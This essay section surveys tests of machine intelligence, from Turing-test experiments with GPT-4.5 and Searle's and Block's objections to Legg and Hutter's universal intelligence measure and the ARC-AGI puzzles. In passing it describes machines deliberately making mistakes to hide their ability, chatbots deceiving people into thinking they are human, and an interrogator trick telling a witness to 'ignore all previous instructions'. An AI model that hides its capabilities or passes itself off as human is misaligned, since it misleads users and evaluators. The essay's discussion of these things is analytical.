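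Turing was more cautious about a harder version of the test. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. In that version, a jury replaces the single interrogator and judges many times, according to a summary of *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*.

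In 1950 Turing also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. So he expected people to get used to the idea, whereas de Garis expected them to panic. Turing did consider the fear that thinking machines would be "too dreadful", and traced it to our wish to keep a "commanding position" over the rest of creation. He thought that people who felt this way needed consolation rather than an argument. That is a fair reply to someone who concludes that machines *cannot* think, but Turing did not discuss the conclusion de Garis's Terrans reach, that nobody should build them.

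### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The first machine to pass the three-party test was a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. They had released the main results in 2025 and added a longer test in the journal version.

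Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the interrogator said which was the human, how sure they were, and why. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. A basic prompt told the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave them some background, such as recent news. A "persona" prompt also told them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers chose this persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models.

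| Machine | Picked as human by undergraduates | Picked as human by Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real people, in both groups and by more than chance would explain. They picked Llama about as often as the real people. A score near 50 per cent could also mean that the interrogators weren't trying, so the experiment included ELIZA as a check. They identified it as the machine 77 per cent of the time, which suggests that most of them were paying attention.

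ELIZA's score also shows that Turing's forecast of 30 per cent would be a low pass mark. GPT-4.5 would pass even without its persona, and ELIZA, a sixty-year-old program, would come within three points of passing with the Prolific group.

Turing had imagined questions about poetry, chess and arithmetic. The interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour and experiences in 50 per cent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's style of writing. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for derailing chatbots, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either.

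### Longer tests, Finnish and speech

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each with 205 new Prolific participants. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, Llama in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. Llama had scored 65 per cent with the earlier Prolific group, but a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

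Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because it would have been trained on much less Finnish. They also let the model write its own persona prompt, which answers the complaint that the researchers had coached it. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, ChatGPT 5.2 passed, with 17 of the final verdicts right, 16 wrong and three judges undecided. Judges who relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right.

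The Finnish games took a long time, but judges asked only about five questions on average, and each participant was judge and respondent at once. There were so few games that the result is also consistent with judges being able to identify the machine two-thirds of the time.

Machines have done worse in other tests. Jones and Bergen cite three-party tests of older models in which people spotted the machine more than 90 per cent of the time, and Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) challenged the claim that language models pass at all. Segersven and Henttonen describe a test among rock climbers in which the model knew the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test using spoken dialogue, human judges were right 73 per cent of the time. That result is arguably the relevant one for De Garis's story, because his household robots would have spoken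 aloud. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues compared people with 37 AI systems on six tasks, from conversation to estimating colours, and found the gap closing.

### Imitation and concealment

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long called the Turing test a test of human gullibility. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, he objects that the 2025 judges were untrained, that the conversations were short, and that GPT-4o, without a persona, did worse than ELIZA. The last point is a little unfair, since the two-point difference is too small to be meaningful. But even GPT-4.5, with the basic prompt, did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

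The persona supports Marcus's case better. It doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36 to 73 per cent, without making the model any more intelligent. The score is not a property of the machine alone, because it also depends on the judges. Llama with its persona scored 20 points higher with one group of judges than with the other.

Jones and Bergen accept much of this, and suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems. But they deny that a machine could pass by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. This doesn't follow, because a machine can win on slang and typing errors if interrogators judge by them. Jones and Bergen also wonder whether the human witnesses would have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them, too, to play a slangy 19-year-old.

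A machine may also have to hide what it can do. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and after thirty seconds gets the answer 105,621, instead of the correct 105,721. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate.

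The test therefore cannot measure intelligence above human level. A machine far cleverer than humans could at best pass by acting like a human, and it would score the same as a machine that was only our equal. The test cannot identify the threshold of concern if that threshold lies above human level.

### Searle and Block

Two philosophers argued that even a perfect performance would prove too little. In 1980 John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in Chinese characters, and the book tells him which characters to pass back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same rules would not understand Chinese either, because it would do nothing more than he does.

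The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. The whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, much as a brain understands things that no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the book, do everything in his head, and still not understand a word. His critics say that he would then be running a second mind that he couldn't access, which is strange but not contradictory.

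Ned Block's 1981 objection concerns how a machine produces its answers. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length and replies by looking up a suitable next line. It would talk as well as a person, but Block thought it would have no intelligence at all.

Nobody could build it. Take a conversation of eight messages with 50 characters each, and suppose that only two characters on average could sensibly come next at any point. The number of conversations to store is then

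2⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹²⁰,

while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Turing and his colleague Max Newman had made a similar point in the 1952 broadcast, where they said that searching by brute force might take thousands of millions of years. But Block was attacking a definition, and a definition of intelligence fails if it has even one possible counterexample.

Turing said in the broadcast that he did not want to define thinking. If passing the test is only evidence of intelligence, Block's machine is a weak objection, because any machine that passes in practice must work some other way. The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* adds that passing counts as evidence of intelligence but failing doesn't count against it. Turing had allowed for this too, since a machine might think so differently from us that it played the game badly.

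Searle's objection is harder to answer, because he denies that running a program is enough for understanding, however well the machine performs. Turing had already replied to a similar objection from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. He said that by Jefferson's standard, the only way to know that another person thinks would be to be that person. Searle's supporters can respond that other people have brains like ours, which gives us a reason besides their behaviour to believe that they think.

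A government can leave this dispute open, because a program that talks a pensioner out of her savings does the same harm whether or not it understands her. For political purposes, the 2025 result is weak because a few minutes of small talk reveal little about what else a machine can do.

### After the pass

Marcus subtitled his 2025 article "Don't panic", and few people panicked. When the journal version of Jones and Bergen's study appeared in May 2026, the press reported the pass as news again. *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* (Bradley, 2026) reported GPT-4.5's 73 per cent, and *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported that two models had convinced people they were human. Jones and Bergen worry about deception and warn of "counterfeit people", machines that could replace human company or influence opinion without anyone realising that they are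 machines.

In 2018, before a machine had passed the Turing test, California banned bots from hiding that they are bots in order to sell something or influence a vote. A bot can deceive someone this way in a few short messages, without having to withstand a determined interrogator's questions.

ABC News (2026) found that a year after the pass, many people were taking very seriously the question of whether computers can think. The philosopher David Chalmers said he received several emails a day from people who were convinced that their AI system was conscious. Presumably their own conversations with it had convinced them, rather than a published win rate. De Garis was right that people would respond to the machines they use themselves. But he predicted alarm, and someone who believes a chatbot is conscious may want to protect it.

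Turing's prediction about opinion has not come true either. ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* describes a *Nature* article arguing that current systems already have human-level intelligence, but many people, including Marcus, would contradict it.

Specialists had discounted the test long before any machine passed it. Marcus quotes the AI researchers Pat Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who wrote in 1995 that passing it was not a sensible goal for their field. Pantsar observed in *Intelligence is not deception* (2025), written before the GPT-4.5 result, that earlier reports of passes had had little effect. CHIA, a Cambridge research centre, reports in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), its account of a *Science* article, that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, although its focus on human likeness still influences discussion of AGI.

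Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes a more general habit of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. This can be an excuse for never being impressed, but it can also be a reasonable response to evidence. In 1950 people could reasonably assume that a machine able to hold a conversation would also be able to do most other mental tasks that people can do. Language models showed that a machine can converse without having those other abilities, which was a good reason to stop treating conversation as decisive.

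The public had also had time to adjust. ChatGPT had been available for more than two years when Jones and Bergen released their results, so anyone curious about talking machines could already have tried one. Nobody had agreed in advance what should happen if a machine passed. Turing proposed no ban, inspection or inquiry, and governments could not tell from a win rate of 73 per cent which of these, if any, they needed.

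## A single score for any agent: universal intelligence

The Turing test can't rank machines that are more intelligent than people. For that we need a scale that gives human beings no special place, and IQ tests don't provide one either. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that did about as well as people on IQ tests, but nobody took this as a sign that the programs were as intelligent as people.

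*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a scale meant for anything that acts, from a fly to a supercomputer. Shane Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had already developed a mathematical theory of the perfect learning machine. They collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically, producing an equation that gives any agent a number between 0 and 1.

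### Agents, environments and rewards

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a chess program. The *environment* is whatever it acts on. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent then acts again. Legg and Hutter took the idea of rewards from animal experiments. Experimenters can't explain a task to a rat, so they feed it when it does the right thing.

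In one of their examples, the agent guesses each round how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and it wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses "one" earns 50 cents a round on average. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

The measure of success, V, is the total reward an agent can expect from an environment. How patient an agent should be depends on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 each and earns 1.0 from then on. After 100 rounds the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoided choosing a cut-off by including only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment's rewards then determine how much early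 and late success count.

### Simple environments count most

Legg and Hutter defined the "wide range of environments" as every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those with random events. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, and justified this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

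Legg and Hutter illustrated the principle with a typical IQ question. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the rule is "add two". The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its fifth term is 58. The examiner marks 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. They reasoned that if intelligence includes this preference for simpler rules, a test should reward it on average.

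To measure simplicity they used *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the universal intelligence of an agent π is

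Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ.

Suppose there were only two environments:

| Environment | Complexity K | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Complex | 10 | 1/1024 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The scores are then

A: (0.9 × 1/8) + (0.1 × 1/1024) ≈ 0.1126

B: (0.5 × 1/8) + (1.0 × 1/1024) ≈ 0.0635.

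B masters the complex environment, where A nearly fails, but A's overall score is almost twice B's. A lead of 0.008 in the simple environment adds as much to the overall score as going from complete failure to perfection in the complex one.

The effect is far more extreme for realistic tasks. If the shortest program for the game of chess were 1,000 bits long, chess would have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Legg and Hutter accepted that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, therefore has very low universal intelligence. They ranked it below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, because that program can pick up some regularity in a great many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

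A program with a longer memory scores higher still, and so does one that plans. Legg and Hutter imagined a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a little, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns a lot. An agent that looks only one step ahead will hardly ever climb. AIXI, Hutter's perfect learner, gets the highest possible score, because the measure grew out of the theory of AIXI. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

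Legg and Hutter were not persuaded by Block's machine that looks up its replies or by Searle's Chinese room. They would call a gigantic table of answers intelligent if it succeeded across a huge range of environments. They thought "understanding" mattered only if it affected performance, in which case their score would already reflect it.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

To prove that a program is the shortest one for its job, we would have to check that no shorter program does the same thing. But some shorter programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all programs that do. A short program for an environment therefore gives an upper limit on K, but we usually cannot prove that this limit is the true value. AIXI is impossible to build for the same reason.

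Legg and Hutter replied that a definition need not also serve as a test. They compared intelligence with randomness, which statisticians check with a finite set of tests, although no finite set can prove that a sequence is random. If we defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Defining intelligence by a benchmark has the same problem, since a developer can train a machine to do well on any fixed list of tasks. A definition that nobody can compute at least avoids this problem, but a government that wants to regulate machines needs a test.

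### Algorithmic IQ

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a working test by drawing programs at random and using each as an environment. If we toss a coin to choose each bit, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). Short programs therefore come up more often, so the test needs no separate weighting. The agent's score, which Legg and Veness called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), is its average reward over the sample. De Garis had already used the same abbreviation, but he never said how to measure the quantity it stood for.

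They wrote their environments in BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Each environment could use at most 1,000 computing steps per round, and they discarded programs that exceeded this limit. They ran each program twice, once with all the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. A program that tracked only the average payoff of each action scored lowest, apart from the random agent. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns by trial and error, did better. MC-AIXI, a simplified version of AIXI that can run on a real computer, did best, but it learned slowly and had no advantage in shorter runs. Its score rose when Legg and Veness let it search more before each action.

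They also looked at the environment programs they had generated. Almost 40 per cent had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. By about 30 symbols, many seemed incomprehensible to them. So although each complex environment counts for very little, there are so many that together they matter.

The ranking is reassuring but limited evidence that AIQ measures intelligence. Legg and Veness judged the test by whether it agreed with what they already believed about a handful of small learning programs, and they acknowledged that no experiment could show that an intelligence test is correct. They also had no human score for comparison. Most of their agents faced 10,000 environments for up to 100,000 rounds each, or up to a billion rounds in total. A person making one choice per second without sleeping would need about 32 years to complete a billion rounds.

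### People against a small learning program

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) had already proposed a test that people could take. It was called an "anytime" test because, as New Atlas explained, the examiner can stop it at any time and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test adapts to its subject, whether slow or fast, dull or brilliant, and quickly settles near the right level. The anYnt project's web page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, states that the ultimate goal of this research is to measure apes, humans and machines in the same way.

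In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues tried a simplified version on people and on Q-learning. According to Legg and Veness, each environment had only three, six or nine states, which were randomly connected. Rewards and punishments moved between states along a fixed, randomly chosen path, so a player who worked out the path could collect the rewards and avoid the punishments. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a common file-compression program.

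The people did no better than Q-learning. The version in this experiment keeps a table with an estimate of how good each action is in each state, and updates the estimate after every reward. With nine states and four actions, for example, the table would have 36 entries.

We could conclude that people are less generally intelligent than they suppose. Legg and Hutter had anticipated something like this in 2007. They pointed out that much of the brain specialises in processing what we sense, and wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning programs. People in this experiment could not use language, common sense or any knowledge of the physical world.

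The more natural conclusion is that the test left out most of what makes people intelligent. Legg and Veness suspected that its simple random patterns suited algorithms better than people. Either way, human level on such a test would be a poor political threshold. By this measure, machines had reached human level without giving anyone reason for alarm, and they had done so before the debate about them began. The computer scientist Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, the same year de Garis introduced the word "artilect".

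### Choosing the reference machine

A program's length depends on its programming language, so mathematicians define Kolmogorov complexity relative to a *reference machine*, an idealised computer with its own language. Switching to another reference machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. For some purposes this hardly matters, because the translator's length does not grow with the length of what is being described.

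The choice of language can greatly affect how agents rank. Suppose that, for the two environments in the earlier example, another language has a short command for the complex one but needs a longer program for the simple one, so that their complexities swap. Agent A now scores 0.0134 and agent B scores 0.1255, which puts B far ahead even though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can almost entirely determine an agent's score. They imagined an environment in which the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where it receives the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", where it receives nothing. A suitable reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999. An agent that happens to choose the right first action then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores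 below 0.001. The environment can be set up so that AIXI's first action leads to hell, which gives AIXI almost the lowest possible score even though it is supposed to be the perfect agent.

Leike and Hutter also showed that any behaviour a computer could carry out can score as close as we like to the top of the scale if we choose a suitable reference machine. Such a machine gives most of the weight to an environment that works normally while the agent sticks to the chosen behaviour, but gives no further reward once it deviates. No other agent can then do much better. Even an agent that does nothing can score as almost maximally intelligent. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

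Defenders of the measure can reply that these reference machines are absurd and nobody would choose one. Legg and Hutter noticed the problem in 2007 and suggested using only simple reference machines. They expected the choice among these to make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness offered some evidence for this from AIQ, whose results changed little when they varied the number of symbols available or swapped the order of reward and observation. But these were small changes to the only reference machine they had tried.

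It is also hard to say exactly what makes a reference machine absurd. One proposal is to accept a reference machine only if it and some ordinary machine can imitate each other with short translators. Leike and Hutter objected that we would then have to choose the ordinary machine. Their own figures suggest that this requirement could also admit a machine rigged to favour a simple behaviour, such as doing nothing, because the translators in both directions can be fairly short. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to find a natural choice by asking which machines other machines could most easily imitate, but proved that this method gives no answer.

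We can still reject some rankings as worse than others, such as one that rates doing nothing as brilliant, but the objection means we can't treat the choice of reference machine as a harmless convention, like a unit of length. Switching from metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller, but switching reference machines can reverse the order of two AI systems. If a treaty limited universal intelligence, every developer would have an interest in which machine the negotiators chose.

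### Amendments since 2025

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts Legg and Hutter's informal definition among those closest to a consensus. There is less agreement about their mathematical version. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This criticism seems fair, because even if we should believe the simplest explanation of what we see, it does not follow that success at simple tasks matters more than success at complicated ones. For example, a hospital choosing an AI system to diagnose patients would not care how well it guessed coin tosses.

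*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how much energy intelligence requires, replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. Anyone can calculate that score, but somebody has to choose the tasks and weights, so the result is an ordinary benchmark average and no longer universal.

Researchers also disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should include limits on resources. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources", and François Chollet bases his definition on how efficiently a system learns. Legg and Hutter opposed including limits on computing resources. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent than the person. Their measure rewards agents that learn quickly from little experience, but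 it doesn't account for how much computing they use.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave up the single score in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which uses 18 scales to rate what a task demands. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial navigation and understanding other minds, as well as several kinds of knowledge. The same scales describe what an AI system can do. If a system handles tasks that demand a lot of reasoning but fails when they also demand a lot of chemistry knowledge, we can predict how it will do on a new task. The levels describe the tasks themselves, so unlike IQ scores they do not depend on how well a group of people did.

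These profiles would be more useful to a regulator than Υ, because a regulator could set a limit on one ability and ignore the rest. But they depend on human judgement about which abilities to include and what each level means. *Scales++* (2025), which applies the method, had a language model rate each task from 0 to 5 on each scale. If a machine could handle every task rated 5 on such a scale, the scale could not measure its ability any further until somebody added a higher level.

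*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) returned to a single scale, this time with no fixed upper limit. Its test updates one that Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado devised in 1998, in which people continued sequences of letters. A typical sequence in the new version is Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, where the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The pipeline rejects ambiguous items such as *a, b, b, c, c*, which could continue with either *c* or *d*.

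The reference machine is a language model. An item's difficulty depends on how improbable the best hint is under the model, given the part of the sequence already shown, and on how long the model then takes to work out the answer. Difficulty is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the search needed to find the solution. Because the measure includes running time, it avoids the main obstacle to calculating Kolmogorov complexity, although in practice the search may miss the best hint. Because the examiner starts from the rule and generates the sequence, a fairly weak model can produce questions that much stronger models cannot answer.

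Of the 151 items generated, 51 passed all the checks with a small model, Qwen3-14B, as the reference. Twelve language models then took the test. They did worse on harder items, with a correlation of −0.79, where −1 would mean that success always fell as difficulty rose. Their scores agreed fairly well with an independent index based on other benchmarks. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, got two-thirds correct at 129 bits and one-third at 190. The hardest item was at 380 bits, so the test could measure much better machines, although it has few items at the upper end.

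The choice of reference machine is still a problem. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by about nine bits at the point where each gets half the items right. With another small model, Phi-4, as the reference and a partly different set of items, the two are level. A language model makes more sense as a reference than an arbitrary mathematical machine, since it reflects what people find natural to describe. But there are many language models to choose from, and a new one comes out every few weeks.

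### A scale without a human mark

No people took Hernández-Orallo's new test, so we don't know how many bits would correspond to human ability. None of this work shows where humans fall on its scale. Once we choose a reference machine, Υ ranks every agent between 0 and 1, but the equation doesn't give the human score. Legg and Hutter said that finding it would take experiments.

They returned to the question as part of a Google DeepMind team. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the score to support the idea that machine intelligence forms a continuum with AIXI at the far end, though they call this use "not literal". They describe AGI as roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology.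 They fix the date because better tools make people more capable, which makes human performance "a moving target". Without such a rule, people could count as superintelligent by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

Both descriptions refer to people, and neither comes from the equation. Genewein and colleagues say that because the scale is continuous, they don't need to specify precisely where AGI or superintelligence begins. That is reasonable in a study of how AI might develop, but a law that applies above a certain level has to define that level.

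A score above which machines become dangerous would be even harder to find. A program that could only design new viruses would be dangerous but would score very low, for the same reason that Deep Blue does. The score also doesn't measure whether a machine obeys its makers, which was de Garis's criterion in 1990.

The United Nations could use Algorithmic IQ to enforce the ban that de Garis imagined, since Legg and Veness published the code. But the delegates would still have to agree on a threshold, and the only natural reference point on the scale is zero, the score of an agent that acts at random.

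## Learning unfamiliar tasks: Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet also wanted to measure intelligence across many tasks, but he thought it was a mistake to define the scale without reference to people. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) compared general intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can swim across a lake or climb Everest, although human bodies evolved for neither, but no amount of fitness would help on the surface of Venus. Human minds have similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Chollet therefore rejected an absolute scale and proposed comparing machines with people on tasks that people can do.

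Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles became some of the best-known evidence that machines lacked the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, which almost everyone has. In 2026 machines learned to solve the puzzles, but the people who run the test deny that this amounts to AGI.

### Buying skill

A machine can win at chess by searching through moves, without the whole range of human reasoning that many researchers in the 1970s thought the game required. They were roughly right about people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can assume that a strong player learned it using abilities that would help her with other tasks. The engineers who built Deep Blue, however, learned little beyond how to make a chess machine.

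Chollet concluded that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like by building in their own knowledge of the task or supplying enormous amounts of practice. He described a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by copying the move from the most similar one. With enough examples it could play very well, but it would be useless at a different game until somebody gave it a new set of examples. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of its release to the public, weaker players had found reliable ways to beat it.

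If intelligence is the ability to acquire skills, as Chollet argued, no single skill can prove it. He therefore sided with the critics who raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. In his view, the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to its engineers, who, unlike the program, could have worked on a different problem.

### Two learners with the same score

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. The range is the *scope*, and for human-like intelligence it consists of tasks that matter to people. Efficiency then depends on three other quantities:

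- *Priors* are what the system knows before it starts, expressed as the share of the solution it already contains.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives while practising.
- *Generalisation difficulty* runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the simplest method that worked in practice also works in the test, and it rises as the test demands something different.

Each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

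where "value" is how much we care about the task. The intelligence of the system is the average over the scope.

Take two learners that reach the same final score on a task. The fast one picks up what it needs in 10 rounds of practice and the slow one in 100. Suppose that both start with a quarter of the solution, that the generalisation difficulty is 0.5, and that each round offers information worth 5 per cent of the solution. The slow learner fails to absorb most of this, so the same information counts as new the next time. If we set value and full skill at 1, the results are

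Fast: 0.5 ÷ (0.25 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

Slow: 0.5 ÷ (0.25 + 5) ≈ 0.10.

The fast learner is seven times as intelligent on this task, although the two would tie on an ordinary benchmark. A program with the whole solution built in has nothing to generalise, so it scores 0 however well it performs.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system because Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, relied on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. In practice, he recommended comparing systems with similar prior knowledge by how much practice each needs to reach a fixed level of skill. The definition contains no threshold either. Chollet called general intelligence a spectrum, and researchers have to test people to find the human level.

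### What an ARC task looks like

In the same paper, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. A puzzle shows about three pairs of grids on average, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains a symmetrical pattern with a piece missing, and the second shows the pattern complete. In another, a red shape slides across the grid until it touches a blue one. The solver then receives a new first grid and has to construct the second, including choosing its height and width. An attempt fails if even one cell is wrong, but the solver gets three attempts.

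Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers does not help. The puzzles avoid words, numerals and symbols such as arrows. They rely on a few ideas that, according to one theory in developmental psychology, people have from birth: objects persist, some things pursue goals, small numbers can be compared, and shapes have an inside and an outside. Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles secret so that nobody could prepare for them.

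Chollet chose puzzles that he thought would be hard to mass-produce, since a developer who could generate millions of them could train a system to score well on ARC without making it any better at learning unfamiliar tasks.

### Grids, harder grids and games

For five years, AI systems solved few of the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20 per cent by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the foundation to run later contests. Making language models larger barely improved their performance on ARC. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5 per cent by briefly retraining a model on each puzzle's examples before it answered.

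In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. The foundation regards o3 and its predecessor o1 as the first language models to show some ability to adapt to unfamiliar problems.

Three months later the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the same format but used rules that interact or apply in several steps. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles for the foundation, taking an average of about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the originals. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24 per cent for 20 cents per puzzle. According to ARC Prize's table of results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2 per cent by June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8 per cent in November, with 98.5 per cent on the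 original version. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85 per cent in that year's contest, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25 per cent. Their systems had to run offline, without using the large companies' models.

Part of this progress probably came from training on puzzles similar to ARC's. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received a puzzle as rows of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is ARC's correct colour code, but nobody had told the model the code or that the puzzle came from ARC. The foundation believes that companies, deliberately or not, trained their models on large numbers of similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. Developers can therefore mass-produce ARC puzzles,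 which Chollet had hoped would be impossible.

Even a small model can score well on the original ARC puzzles after narrow training. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, which learned from ARC puzzles alone. After four hours on one chip, it solved about 76 per cent of a public set of the original puzzles, but only about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

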